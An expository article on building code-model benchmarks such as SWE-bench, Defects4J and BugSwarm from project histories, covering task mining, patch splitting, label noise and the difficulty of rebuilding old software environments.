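# Benchmarks built from version-control histories for evaluating code models

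## What a benchmark built from project history contains

A mined benchmark is a set of programming tasks that researchers derive from changes recorded in the history of real software projects. They pick a past change, such as a bug fix, restore the project's files to their state just before it, and ask an AI model to make the change again. The model succeeds if its version passes the project's own tests. The best-known example, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), contains 2,294 such tasks from 12 popular Python projects. AI companies came to quote scores on its human-screened successor, SWE-bench Verified, when they announced new models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company also used the benchmark to track how far its models could act on their own, which it monitors as a possible source of serious risk.

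### The records that a project keeps

Most open-source projects keep their files in Git, a version-control system, and many host them on the website GitHub. A developer saves work as a *commit*, a snapshot of all the project's files with a message, a date and a unique identifier. The *diff* between two commits lists the lines that differ, and a *patch* is a diff in a form that a program can apply to the files. Developers work in parallel on *branches*, separate lines of commits that start from a common point. To ask for a branch to be merged into the main line, a contributor opens a *pull request*, which the project's maintainers review and accept, reject or send back for more work. An *issue* is a ticket where someone reports a bug or requests a feature. Pull requests often name the issue they resolve.

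A *build* turns source files into something that runs, by compiling them where necessary and installing the other software they depend on. A *unit test* is a short piece of code that calls one part of the project and checks the result. Under *continuous integration*, a server builds the project and runs its tests whenever somebody proposes a change, so an active project accumulates years of records of which versions passed. These runs often happen in a *container*, an isolated environment started from an *image*. An image is a stored file system with the operating system, tools, dependencies and code. Benchmark builders like containers because any number of identical ones can be started from one image.

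### One task from start to finish

Django, a Python framework for building websites, supplies nearly half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, according to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025). One of these tasks, django__django-11451, takes its number from the pull request behind it and is small enough to follow line by line.

The issue dates from 8 June 2019. Aymeric Augustin noticed a strange database query while writing tests for an add-on that gives Django sites another way to log users in. In *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, Augustin (2019) traced the query to the way Django checks logins. A site can use several authentication backends, separate pieces of code that can each check the visitor's credentials. When the credentials are meant for another backend, the standard one may receive neither a username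 nor a password. It still searched the database for a user with no username, which the database does not allow, and then ran the password hasher, a deliberately slow function.

The hashing was meant to keep attackers from discovering accounts by timing a site's replies. Without it, a site answers almost at once when a username is unknown and takes much longer when the account is real. The reporter of an earlier ticket on Django's tracker had described this leak and proposed hashing a dummy password to close it. Augustin argued that skipping the hashing when credentials are absent would not reopen the leak, since different backends take different amounts of time anyway.

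Maintainers accepted the argument and merged a fix on 10 June. The *before tree* of the task is the whole of Django as it stood just before that change. (Django's tasks in SWE-bench average about 6,400 files and 407,000 lines of code.) The *after tree* is the same set of files with the original change applied. The part of the change that does not touch tests is the *reference patch*, the known correct solution, and here it consists of two added lines. In outline, with descriptions in place of the surrounding code:

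```
    (no username? look for a login name under another label, such as email)
+   if username is None or password is None:
+       return
    (search the database for this user; if nobody matches, hash anyway)
```

The rest of the change is the *test patch*, which the model never sees. It adds a test that tries to log in with no credentials, then only a username, then only a password, and checks that each attempt triggers no database queries or calls to the hasher. In Debian's *test_auth_backends.py*, a later copy of the file from Django 4.2, three test classes inherit this test, so it runs against three kinds of user account.

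The new test fails on the before tree because the useless query still runs. It passes with the reference patch, so it is a *fail-to-pass test*. Older tests in the same file pass with or without the patch. These *pass-to-pass tests* detect damage to behaviour that already worked. One checks that the hasher runs exactly once whether or not the username exists, so a model that skipped hashing for unknown users to save time would bring back the timing leak and fail the task.

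A model attempting the task receives the before tree and an *instruction*, which is the only description of the task it is given. In SWE-bench the instruction is essentially the text of the issue. The model usually works as an agent, meaning it runs in a loop with tools for reading files, editing them and executing commands. Software called the *harness* starts the container, runs the agent and calls the *grader*. The grader applies the test patch and the model's change to the before tree, runs the tests and reports whether the task is solved. Jimenez and colleagues count a task as solved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes, and they treat a missing result as a failure.

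This task is easier than it looks because Augustin's ticket already proposes the two lines and marks where they belong. Some researchers call such hints a solution leak and consider them a defect. Brand and Denain disagree because real bug reports often suggest a fix and many projects ask reporters for one. Their argument seems right as a defence of the task's realism, but it is less help to somebody who wants to know whether a model can find a fix unaided. The score does not distinguish between a model that found the fix itself and one that followed the hint.

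### Why graders run tests instead of comparing text

Grading a patch by its resemblance to the reference patch would be simpler than running tests, but it would penalise correct patches that are written differently. In the Django task, a model could write one check at the top of the function that returns if there is no password, and another after the search for a login name that returns if there is still no username. The code and its placement would differ from the reference patch, but the function would behave the same way and pass every test.

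Now take a patch that is nearly identical to the reference and wrong. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company's researchers gave the model GPT-5.2 a short hint and asked it to recall this fix from memory. The model produced the same two lines, word for word, but put them *above* the step that looks for a login name under another label:

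```
+   if username is None or password is None:
+       return
    (no username? look for a login name under another label, such as email)
    (search the database for this user; if nobody matches, hash anyway)
```

OpenAI describes this as the exact reference patch. That is reasonable as evidence of memorisation, but the code has a bug. On a site where people log in by email address, the username is missing at first and the next step would have filled it in. The misplaced check returns before that step, so nobody can log in that way. The new test would still pass, since all three of its incomplete logins still end without a query. An older test would fail, because it logs a user in by email and password, which this patch prevents. So the fail-to-pass test alone would have accepted a change that locks out users, and a text comparison would have ranked it above the correct alternative.

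Reference patches also tend to contain more than the issue calls for. Jimenez and colleagues read a small sample and found that developers often made structural improvements in the same change or prevented problems that nobody had reported yet. A grader that compared text would penalise a model for omitting these extra changes, while running the tests allows for different solutions.

Tests check only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. Jimenez and colleagues caution that passing the tests does not guarantee reliable code, since a model's solution can pass and still be less thorough, efficient or readable than a developer's.

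### From bug collections to SWE-Bench Pro

Software engineers were mining project histories well before language models could write useful patches. They wanted realistic bugs for trying out testing and debugging tools, but most studies used faults that researchers had planted by hand. *Defects4J* (Just, Jalali and Ernst, 2014) instead offered 357 real bugs from five open-source Java programs. Each came with at least one test that failed on the faulty version and passed on the fixed one. Software found the candidate bugs, and the three researchers reviewed the diffs themselves to remove changes unrelated to the bug.

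Collections like this suited test-suite-based repair, in which a program searches for a patch that makes a failing test suite pass. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) describes an early trial of this approach on Defects4J. Each entry in *Bugs.jar*, a later Java collection, had to include the buggy code, a written bug report, at least one failing and one passing test, and the developer's patch. A SWE-bench task contains little more than this.

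Hand curation limited the size of these collections. *BugSwarm* (Tomassi, Dmeiri and colleagues, 2019) automated the work by harvesting records from a continuous-integration service. It gathered 3,091 pairs of failing and passing versions of Java and Python projects, each packaged in a container.

SWE-bench took the fail-then-pass test from test-suite-based repair, where the tests are the specification and the repair program works directly from them. In SWE-bench, the model instead works from the issue, which averages 195 words of prose, and is graded on tests it cannot read. This is much closer to a programmer's ordinary job, but the issue and the tests can imply different correct solutions, and many of the errors in mined benchmarks come from this mismatch.

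SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks were filtered from roughly 90,000 pull requests. The average reference patch edits 32.8 lines in 1.7 files, and the median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for vague issue texts and unfair tests, with three developers reviewing each task, and kept 500. Brand and Denain report that 87% of these are bug fixes, and that the developers expected about 90% to take an experienced engineer less than an hour.

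Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) made SWE-Bench Pro partly because many existing tasks were small. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, they point out that 161 of the 500 Verified tasks, including django-11451, need a change of only one or two lines. They excluded edits of ten lines or fewer, and their reference patches average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. Of Pro's 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, 276 come from the private code of start-up companies, and 858 are kept private so that Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, can later check for overfitting to the public tasks. The instructions are also longer, because people rewrote each issue, added a list of requirements and supplied the names of any functions or classes that the tests call by name.

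Other groups have extended the method to more programming languages or automated it to keep adding new tasks; *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) lists several benchmarks of both kinds. A few have begun to move away from mining project histories. DeepSWE, a newer benchmark that *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) surveys, has 113 original tasks whose solutions were never part of any project's public history.

A score on these benchmarks is a *resolved rate*, the share of tasks on which the submitted change passes every graded test. In 2023 the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench. A year later GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of Verified but only 16% of the original set, so much of the apparent improvement came from the change of tasks. By February 2026 the top score on Verified had reached 80.9%. On the public part of Pro, the best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5, resolved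 43.6%, while no model reached 20% on the start-ups' code. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended that developers report results on Pro instead.

### From history to score

Nearly all mined benchmarks are built and used in the same way. The builders choose a past change and recover the before tree. They split the change into a reference patch and a test patch, then reconstruct an environment in which the old code still runs. They run the tests before and after applying the reference patch to identify the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, then store the instruction with an image of the environment. To evaluate a model, a harness starts a container from that image and lets the model work on the task. The grader runs the tests on the model's submission, and the score is the share of tasks that pass.

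## Choosing commits and forming before-and-after pairs

Benchmark builders have to decide what counts as a single change, which source tree represents the code before it, and which changes are worth keeping. For SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues collected 16,914 pull requests from Django alone and turned 850 of them into tasks. The units that builders have used include the merged pull request that closes an issue, the failed build followed by a successful one, and the pair of neighbouring commits that both build. The choice of unit largely determines what kind of work a benchmark measures and what kind of labelling errors it contains.

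### Merged pull requests that close an issue

SWE-bench takes the pull request as its unit. Jimenez and colleagues began with the 100 most downloaded Python packages of August 2023, found their repositories on GitHub and checked that the licences allowed free use. The benchmark draws on 12 projects. A script kept each pull request that met three conditions:

1. Maintainers merged it, which shows that they accepted the change.
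2. It resolves an issue. The script searches the title, description and commit messages for a number sign followed by digits, and checks whether the word in front is one like "fixes", "closes" or "resolves".
3. It edits at least one file whose path contains a word such as "test" or "testing".

A pull request that meets all three criteria supplies the instruction, the repository as it was before the change, the solution and the tests. Nobody has to read the pull requests, so the method scales well.

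These conditions only approximate what a benchmark builder wants. Developers write "fixes" beside an issue number to show what they intended, but the change may solve only part of the problem or several problems at once. An edit to a test file may add a new test or correct a typo. Running the tests later removes many bad candidates, but it cannot show that an issue and a pull request are mismatched.

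About 12% of the pull requests, 11,407 in all, met the conditions, and installation and testing then removed four in five of those. About 17% of Django's pull requests met the conditions, compared with 4% for Flask, another web framework, which ended up with 11 tasks. A project whose contributors link issues and edit tests in the same pull request yields more tasks than an equally busy project whose contributors do this less often, which probably explains part of Django's large share of SWE-bench.

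*SWE-rebench V2* (2026) describes a search through 29.5 million pull requests from 145,000 repositories. Requiring tests removed a large fraction of them, and requiring a linked issue as well shrank the pool almost tenfold. The builders therefore also accepted pull requests without an issue and generated the instruction from the pull request's description and patch. This recovers many usable changes, but an instruction generated from the patch can contain hints about the solution that no bug reporter would have given.

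### A failed build followed by a successful one

For BugSwarm, Tomassi and colleagues ignored issues and read the records of Travis CI, a continuous-integration service. Their program PairMiner works through one project at a time:

1. It downloads the list of all builds that the service has run for the project.
2. It sorts the builds by branch and pull request. The service keeps a single chronological list, where a failure on one contributor's branch may sit just before a success on somebody else's.
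3. Within each group, it looks for a failed build whose immediate successor passed.
4. It finds the commits that triggered the two builds.
5. It compares the jobs inside the builds. A build can consist of several jobs, for instance one for each supported version of Python. PairMiner keeps two jobs as a pair if they have the same configuration and the first failed while the second passed.

Because the configuration stays the same, a change in the code probably caused the different outcome. PairMiner searched 10.2 million jobs from 670 projects and found 447,790 pairs.

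This method does not depend on a developer's wording, since a server recorded the failure and the success when they happened. But it has a large gap, which Tomassi and colleagues acknowledge. PairMiner misses a fix committed together with the test that exposes the bug, because no earlier test detected the bug and the builds passed. It would have missed the Django login fix for this reason. BugSwarm and SWE-bench therefore collect largely different changes, because BugSwarm covers breakages that a project's existing checks caught, while SWE-bench covers problems that those checks missed and somebody later reported in an issue.

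### Neighbouring commits that both pass

Wang, Wang and Nie (2026), in *TESTEVO-BENCH*, paired neighbouring commits from Java projects and required both versions to build and to pass their own tests. At first sight such a pair contains nothing to solve, since nothing fails. The task appears when the tests of one version run on the code of the other:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| **Old tests** | pass | fail if the developers had to update a test |
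| **New tests** | fail if the developers wrote a test for new behaviour | pass |

In the jcasbin project, for example, a developer changed a function to find a pattern anywhere in a text instead of requiring the whole text to match. In the same change, the developer added a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. A model attempting this task receives the changed code and has to write such a test itself. If its test passes on both versions, the attempt does not count, because the test does not detect the change. Between 17% and 20% of the tests from the four agents in the study were redundant in this way.

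The two commits must also be at most 12 hours apart. The builders discard refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. They also require a link between test and code, which they establish by recording which methods each test calls while it runs.

### Finding the before tree

Every Git commit records its parent, the commit it builds on. For an ordinary commit, the parent is the before tree. A merge commit has two parents, the main line as it stood before the merge and the tip of the contributor's branch. Only the main-line parent can serve as the before tree, because the branch already contains the contributor's work. In *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this choice by excluding all merge commits from TEBench, their benchmark of test maintenance. They reasoned that the individual commits on the branch were already candidates.

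Many maintainers *squash* a pull request when they accept it, combining its commits into one. The combined commit has a single parent, which gives an unambiguous before tree, but squashing erases the intermediate steps, and these are hard to reconstruct. In *AtomicCommitBench*, Lin, Zhou and Li (2026) squashed 800 runs of two to eight consecutive commits from ten Python projects and asked AI agents to sort the edits back into commits. In 35.4% of the runs, at least one file contained edits from different commits, so sorting by file could not have worked. The best agent scored 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the developers' own grouping. A benchmark builder who mines squashed pull requests therefore has to take each one whole, including any unrelated work.

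GitHub's record of a pull request includes its base commit, so Jimenez and colleagues did not need to reconstruct anything. To guard against project owners rewriting history and removing that commit, they copied every repository to a mirror on the day they collected its tasks.

BugSwarm had a harder problem. When a contributor opens a pull request, Travis CI does not test the contributor's version by itself. It merges that version with the current main line, tests the result and later discards this temporary merge. A pair might look like this, with the days added for illustration:

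```
failing build:   contributor's second version  +  main line on Monday
passing build:   contributor's third version   +  main line on Wednesday
```

Neither of the combined trees exists in the project's permanent history. Travis CI does keep the temporary commit's message, which identifies the two merged commits, so PairMiner can look them up and a later program can repeat the merge. If the contributor has since squashed those commits, the pair can be recovered only if GitHub still offers an archive of the files. Tomassi and colleagues could recover both versions for 89% of the pairs from ordinary commits, but for only 35% of those from pull requests.

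In the example, the difference between the two trees also includes everything that other people added to the main line on Tuesday, which is unrelated to the contributor's fix.

### Splitting the diff by file path

Once builders have both trees, they must split the diff into a reference patch and a test patch. Jimenez and colleagues put changes to any file whose path contains a testing keyword into the test patch, and all other changes into the reference patch. This works well for a simple change like the Django fix.

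It goes wrong with files that tests need but whose paths do not contain the keyword. A *fixture* is a data file that a test reads, and a *snapshot* is a stored copy of the output that a test expects. Suppose a pull request repairs an HTML parser and contains three files:

```
parser/html.py          the repair                        → reference patch
tests/test_html.py      a new test                        → test patch
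fixtures/broken.html    the page that triggers the bug    → reference patch
```

The third file, a page that the new test needs as input, was wrongly left out of the test patch. The model never receives the page, and the grader adds only the test patch, so the new test fails on every submission. A misplaced snapshot also makes correct submissions fail, because the test compares their new output with the old expected output. Helper code that the tests import can cause the same failure if it sits outside the test folder.

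Such a task can pass the usual validation, because builders apply both patches and the reference patch supplies the missing page. Jimenez and colleagues checked their splitting script in much the same way, by applying both halves and comparing the test results with those of the original pull request. This shows that the script lost nothing, but not that it put every file in the right half, and they give no count of misplaced files.

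The opposite mistake occurs when production code has a testing word in its path. For example, Django's source code for a toolkit that helps people test their own websites is in a folder named `django/test`. A keyword rule would put a repair to this toolkit into the test patch. If that were the whole repair, the new test would pass from the start and the candidate would be dropped. But a repair that also changed code in other folders could become a task, and the grader would then supply part of the solution, possibly overwriting what the model had written.

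Java projects that use the build tool Maven are easier to split, because by convention production code goes under `src/main` and everything for the tests goes under `src/test`. Shang and colleagues use this layout to construct a middle version of each project, with all of the original commit's changes except those to test files. The agent therefore starts with new code and old tests. Tests in one commit can still depend on each other, so Wang, Wang and Nie drop any test that relies on other changes the same commit makes to the test folder.

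### How few candidates survive

Selection can be strict, as it was for TEBench. Shang and colleagues started from the 17 Java projects in Defects4J and removed three that did not use Maven, leaving 14 projects with 67,670 commits.

| Stage | What it removes | Commits left |
|---|---|---|
| All commits | | 67,670 |
| Reading the diffs | commits from before 2019 (2016 for projects with little recent history); commits that do not change both production code and tests; edits to nothing but imports, annotations or comments | 6,169 |
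| Running the tests | versions that do not compile or that fail for unrelated reasons; test edits with no effect on results or coverage; test edits with no verifiable link to the code change | 561 |
| Quality control | merge commits; test changes of fewer than 5 or more than 200 lines; repeated changes to the same test | 314 |

Fewer than one commit in 200 became a task. The middle stage also shows the limits of SWE-bench's third condition, that a pull request must edit a test file. About half of the commits that failed this stage, or roughly 2,800, changed both production code and tests, but the test edits had no measurable effect because developers had only moved tests, reworded comments or tidied the style. An edited test file is therefore weak evidence of a usable test, and a builder who skips the execution step will collect many tasks without one.

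TestEvo-Bench applies most of its filters to whole projects. Wang, Wang and Nie found 2,262 Java projects on GitHub with an open-source licence, a Maven build file and at least 500 stars, but only 248 of these built and ran their existing tests without trouble. They extracted 59,950 records of possible test changes from the latest 300 commits of each of the 248 projects, and these records yielded 1,255 tasks from 91 projects.

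Builders require a suitable licence so that they can redistribute the code. They also require a minimum number of stars, as a rough sign that people use and maintain the project. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) requires about 100 stars and at least 10,000 lines of code. Date limits keep the software recent enough to run. Limits on the size of a change exclude trivial edits and large reorganisations, in which nobody can tell which test belongs to which edit.

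Together, however, the filters favor popular, well-tested projects and changes of moderate size. A few projects can also supply most of the tasks, as in TEBench, where three of the ten projects account for 211 of the 314 tasks. A high score on such a benchmark is good evidence of how a model performs on similar changes, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform on a company's old, poorly tested code.

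### What each unit measures

The mining rules also determine which kinds of programming a benchmark contains, sometimes without the builders intending it. Issues can report bugs or request features, so SWE-bench could in principle cover both. But Jimenez and colleagues removed every task whose tests call a function or class that the reference patch introduces, since a model could not guess its name. New features usually introduce new names, so this filter is probably one reason why bug fixes dominate SWE-bench Verified. Builders who want to measure feature work have to select for it, as FEA-Bench's builders did, according to the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026).

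Requiring a fail-to-pass test also excludes most performance work. If a change only makes a program faster, ordinary tests pass both before and after it, so it has no fail-to-pass test. The Django login fix, which mainly saved unnecessary work, became a task only because its test counts that work directly. To measure optimisation in general, a builder would need to find commits another way and grade them by running time.

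The effect of the unit is clearest in test maintenance. TestEvo-Bench tells the agent which test file and which changed methods are relevant, and the best agents succeed on 77.5% of the tasks that need new tests and 74.6% of those that need updated ones. TEBench gives the agent the whole project and has it find the affected tests. Shang and colleagues score this search with F1, which combines the share of an agent's picks that are correct with the share of affected tests it finds. All seven agent configurations they tried scored between 45.7% and 49.4%.

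The two sets of figures measure different things, so they cannot be compared directly. In TEBench, agents averaged about 60% on tests that the code change had broken and only 36% on stale tests, which still pass but no longer check the behaviour they were written for. Agents found broken tests by running them, which does not identify stale ones. A benchmark that accepts only failing tests as evidence of a task would not have revealed this weakness.

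Many security data sets use the function as their unit. They start from public vulnerability records, follow the links to the patches and label the functions that those patches changed. A model then has to recognise vulnerable code, and the benchmark scores its answers only against these labels, so their accuracy matters far more than in a benchmark that runs tests.

### "Fixes" that fix no bug

Tomassi and colleagues warned that when a failed build is followed by a successful one, the supposed fix might only delete the faulty code or disable the failing test. In *Critical Review of BugSwarm for Fault Localization and Program Repair*, which appeared the same year as BugSwarm, Durieux and Abreu (2019) set out to measure how much of BugSwarm consisted of real bug fixes.

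They retrieved 2,949 of the 3,091 pairs, extracted the code from the containers and compared the failing and passing versions. Failing tests caused 62% of the failures, style-checker rejections 11%, compilation errors 10%, and documentation errors, all in a single project, 6%. Pairs often shared a failing commit, and only 1,767 commits were distinct. Developers typically repaired a build in 33 minutes. The commit message for 34 of the repairs was "Added missing javadoc", which refers to Java documentation.

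The patches were also enormous. They averaged 1,026 changed lines, compared with 4 in Defects4J and 8 in Bears, a similar collection made from Travis CI records. Durieux and Abreu then kept only distinct pairs in which a test had failed and the developer had changed source files but no tests. That left 163, which they read by hand. They judged 112 to be bug fixes and 40 to be something else, and could not decide about 11. They concluded that 3.6% of BugSwarm was suitable for evaluating tools that locate or repair bugs. (A summary box in the same paper gives slightly different totals, 99 bug fixes among 146 pairs.)

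Two of BugSwarm's creators, Tomassi and Rubio-González (2019), corrected several of the critics' claims the same year in *A Note About*. The 142 pairs that seemed to be missing had results that varied from run to run, and the original paper had openly counted them. Pairs shared commits because BugSwarm paired jobs, and one build can run several jobs on the same code. Some duplicate patches exist because Travis CI can build a pull request twice.

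Their main objection was that BugSwarm was meant to record the failures that occur in real projects. Users could filter it by patch size, number of failing tests and other properties. They argued that a data set restricted to what current repair tools can handle would not help the field advance. They did not contest the average of 1,026 lines.

That average gives a poor idea of a typical pair. According to the original BugSwarm paper, 54% of the pairs change at most 20 lines, so a minority of very large patches must be raising the mean. Temporary merges may explain some of them, since the comparison includes any changes that reached the main line between the two builds. The critics make the stronger case about the labels, though, because a quarter of the pairs they read by hand fixed no bug, even after strict filtering. Filtering helps researchers who know what to exclude, but a repair rate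 computed over the whole collection would count documentation errors as bugs.

### Tangled commits

Bug-fixing commits are often *tangled*, meaning that they mix several purposes, such as a repair, a renamed variable and an improved log message. Early estimates of how often this happens were rough. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020) recount in *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* that Herzig and Zeller examined 3,047 bug-fixing commits from five Java projects in 2013 and could not classify 2,498 of them. They found that 298 of the remaining 549 were tangled. Herzig and Zeller cautiously put the overall rate at no less than 15% because they had to leave out so many commits. In the same year, Nguyen and others found that about 22% of 1,296 bug-fixing commits were tangled.

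Herbold and colleagues labelled individual lines to measure how much of each commit was part of the bug fix. With help from volunteer researchers, they labelled 289,904 changed lines in 3,498 commits, covering 2,328 bugs from 28 Java projects. Four people independently labelled each line as part of the fix or as something else, such as a test, documentation, white space or refactoring. A label counted if at least three of them agreed.

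Herbold and colleagues estimate that only 17% to 32% of the changed lines in a bug-fixing commit fix the bug. Most of the rest are tests and documentation. In production code, the share rises to between 66% and 87%. The ranges are wide because labellers found the task difficult. No three of them agreed on 14.3% of the lines in production files, usually because they could not settle whether an edit belonged to the fix. Herbold and colleagues estimate that between 3% and 47% of the data is noise, depending on its intended use, unless someone separates the fixes from other changes by hand.

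The production-code figure is the relevant one for a mined benchmark, since the path rule already separates out most tests. By that figure, roughly 13% to 34% of the changed production lines may be unrelated to the bug. Much of this is harmless; if the reference patch also renames a variable, for example, a model isn't penalized for keeping the old name. But if the test patch checks an unrelated change, a model that solves the stated problem will fail for omitting work that nobody described. Manual cleaning prevented this in Defects4J, but it is hardly feasible for the large collections that came later.

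### Labels for vulnerable code

Tangling does more harm when labels come directly from commits. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, examined four collections of C and C++ functions, each with a different source of labels. Big-Vul, the collection based on public vulnerability records, has 188,636 functions. It labels a function as vulnerable if a security patch changed any line in it, and labels the other functions in the same files as safe. A patch that fixes one vulnerable function and adjusts ten callers therefore produces eleven functions labeled as vulnerable.

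Devign selects commits by searching their messages for keywords and checking the results manually. D2A runs a program that scans code for likely errors and uses the warnings that disappear after a bug fix. Juliet consists of artificial examples.

Croft and colleagues read functions labelled as vulnerable and judged whether each was relevant to the reported vulnerability or warning. This standard is lenient because it does not require that an attacker could exploit the code, yet between 20% and 71% of these labels in the three real-world collections were wrong. The researchers did not assess the "safe" labels, since nobody can prove that a piece of code has no vulnerability.

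Duplicates made up between 17% and 99% of the entries in the affected collections. If copies of the same function appear in both the training data and the test data, a model can score well by memorizing them. Removing the duplicates lowered the measured performance of LineVul, a leading vulnerability detection model, by up to 82%.

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) responds to such problems with PrimeVul, a data set with better labels and a more realistic mix of functions. The paper uses PrimeVul to reassess seven code models and to show how Big-Vul's flaws affect training and evaluation. It also introduces a stricter score, the share of vulnerable functions that a model misses when it may raise false alarms on at most 0.5% of the safe ones. The limit is sensible because safe functions greatly outnumber vulnerable ones in real code, so a detector that often flagged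 safe functions would give its users too many false alarms to handle.

### Issues that do not match their pull requests

Benchmarks in the style of SWE-bench depend on another inherited label, the link between an issue and a pull request. Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, checked this link for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They read the issue, the pull request, the discussions of both and any related changes, and found a mismatch in 68 tasks, or 13.6%. Some of these tasks had more than one problem:

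| Problem | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The pull request was faulty or incomplete and needed a later correction | 30 | A fix in SymPy, a mathematics library, caused random test failures |
| The pull request does more than the issue describes | 22 | A change to Sphinx, a documentation tool, closes three issues, but the instruction contains one |
| The issue lacks details that came up in later discussion | 18 | A reporter supplied essential code only after a maintainer asked for it |
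| The pull request completes an earlier fix | 3 | Half of the solution to a Django task is already in the before tree |
| The tests require exact wording that the issue does not give | 1 | A test in Astropy, an astronomy library, checks a complete error message |

The 13.6% is the rate of mismatched pairs, not of wrong grades. When a pull request does more than its issue describes, or the issue lacks essential details, a correct solution may well fail. When the pull request is faulty, its tests may accept an incomplete solution. An earlier fix in the before tree also makes the task easier. The last row depends heavily on the definition. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) count any unstated detail that a reasonable solution could get "wrong", and they flag 23% of Verified.

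Mismatches are much more common among the tasks that models fail. Wang, Xu and He looked at the results of 131 agents on the public leaderboard. Of the 34 tasks that no agent had solved, 14 (41%) had a mismatch, compared with 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved. The researchers point out that this correlation does not prove cause, and complicated changes may well be both harder to solve and more likely to have untidy histories. Removing the 68 tasks raised the agents' scores by 2.77 percentage points on average and changed the rank of 84 agents, most by only one or two places.

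People screened the tasks in Verified, and collections without human screening have more mismatches. Two annotators applied the same categories to two such collections and found mismatches in 24.3% of SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in other programming languages, and 44.3% of SWE-Gym, which has 2,438 Python tasks. Screening seems to have worked best on problems that a reader can spot in the task itself. Tests that require unstated wording affect 15.9% of SWE-Gym tasks but only 0.2% of Verified tasks. Faulty pull requests are about equally common in all three collections, at 6% to 8% of tasks, because the evidence against them is in a later pull request that screeners had no reason to look up.

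## Rebuilding the software environment of an old commit

A before tree contains only source code. To run its tests, a benchmark builder also needs a compiler or interpreter, the libraries that the project depends on and a suitable operating system, all in versions that work with code that may be ten years old. Most projects have only a configuration file that names the libraries, and an installer downloads them from third-party servers.

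### Why old commits stop building

Suppose a project from 2018 requires version 1.4 or later of some library. Developers call such a dependency *unpinned* because the exact version isn't fixed. In 2018 the installer installed version 1.5 and every test passed. Today it installs 5.0, which lacks a function that the project calls, so the tests fail even though the project's code hasn't changed. SWE-bench has this weakness. Epoch AI, a research group that runs AI benchmarks, reports that SWE-bench's build scripts generally don't pin versions. One Django script, for example, allows any version of the asgiref package from 3.3.2 upwards.

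Pinning an exact version helps only as long as somebody still offers the file at the same address. To find out what breaks in practice, Zhu and Rubio-González (2023), in *On the Reproducibility of Software Defect Datasets*, reran 1,795 of BugSwarm's Java entries about every 12 days for 13 months. These entries download many of their dependencies each time they run. The researchers diagnosed 1,606 breakages, wrote ten kinds of patch and applied them 2,948 times:

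| What had changed | Repairs |
|---|---|
| Servers stopped accepting an old encryption protocol, TLS 1.0 | 730 |
| Unofficial package archives for Ubuntu, a version of Linux, disappeared | 679 |
| The packages for Ubuntu 12.04 moved to a new address | 392 |
| Maven's central library server began refusing unencrypted connections | 339 |
| A third-party server with old versions of Java went offline | 316 |
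| Other plugins, installers and files moved or disappeared | 401 |
| An unpinned package advanced to an incompatible version | 91 |

Almost all of these changes happened on other people's servers. Hundreds of builds had failed for lack of unofficial archives that they turned out not to need. Unpinned packages account for only 3% of the repairs, but the share is probably higher in Python, because Maven projects usually name exact versions.

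Compilers change too. Zhu and Rubio-González found that the retirement of Java 7 had broken entries in four of the five bug collections they examined. BugSwarm was unaffected because its containers include the Java version each project had used.

### How much of a project's history still builds

In 2014, Tufano and colleagues tried to build every recorded version of 100 Java projects from the Apache Software Foundation. They reported that, on average, 38% of a project's versions compiled. Of all the versions with a Maven build file across all the projects, only 24% compiled.

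A team led by Maes-Bermejo repeated the experiment in 2020. By then, the team could find every commit for only 79 of the 100 projects. In those projects, 22,737 versions had compiled in 2014, but only 14,664 did in 2020, a loss of more than a third. Missing libraries and other external files caused 63% of the failures, while compilation errors caused 3%. The team used Java 8 for everything, so choosing a suitable Java version for each commit would probably allow more of them to compile. But the team only compiled the code, and a benchmark also has to run the tests.

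Bugs that researchers have already packaged should last longer, since each of them worked at least once. In July 2022 Zhu and Rubio-González reran five Java collections and judged each by its own definition of success:

| Collection | Entries | Still reproducible |
|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 864 | 96.9% |
| BugSwarm | 1,795 | 69.0% |
| Bears | 251 | 54.6% |
| GrowingBugs | 570 | 29.8% |
| Bugs.jar | 1,158 | 26.6% |

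BugSwarm's definition is the strictest, and its figure rises to 77.3% if only the failing tests have to match. Bears and Bugs.jar do not specify a Java version, so the researchers used Java 8 even for code from the time of Java 7. An ordinary user would get the researchers' figures, and an expert who debugged each entry would get higher ones.

Defects4J and GrowingBugs are useful to compare because they use the same framework. The maintainers of Defects4J keep copies of the required libraries on their own server. GrowingBugs also downloads from that server, but nobody added the libraries that its new entries need. Of the bugs from the JacksonDatabind project, all 112 in Defects4J still worked, compared with 12 of 39 in GrowingBugs.

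### Recipes written by hand

The most direct way to rebuild an environment is for a person to work out what each version of a project needs and write it down as a script. SWE-bench's builders did this for ranges of versions. Their entries for Matplotlib, a plotting library, look roughly like this:

```
versions 3.1 to 3.4:   Python 3.8, the project's own list of packages,
                       plus image, video and typesetting software
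versions 1.0 to 2.2:   Python 3.5, plus image and video software
```

One set of setup instructions can serve many tasks. SWE-bench's 850 Django tasks, for example, need only 12 environments. Writing the instructions by hand is practical for SWE-bench because it covers just 12 projects, but it would take far more work for thousands of projects.

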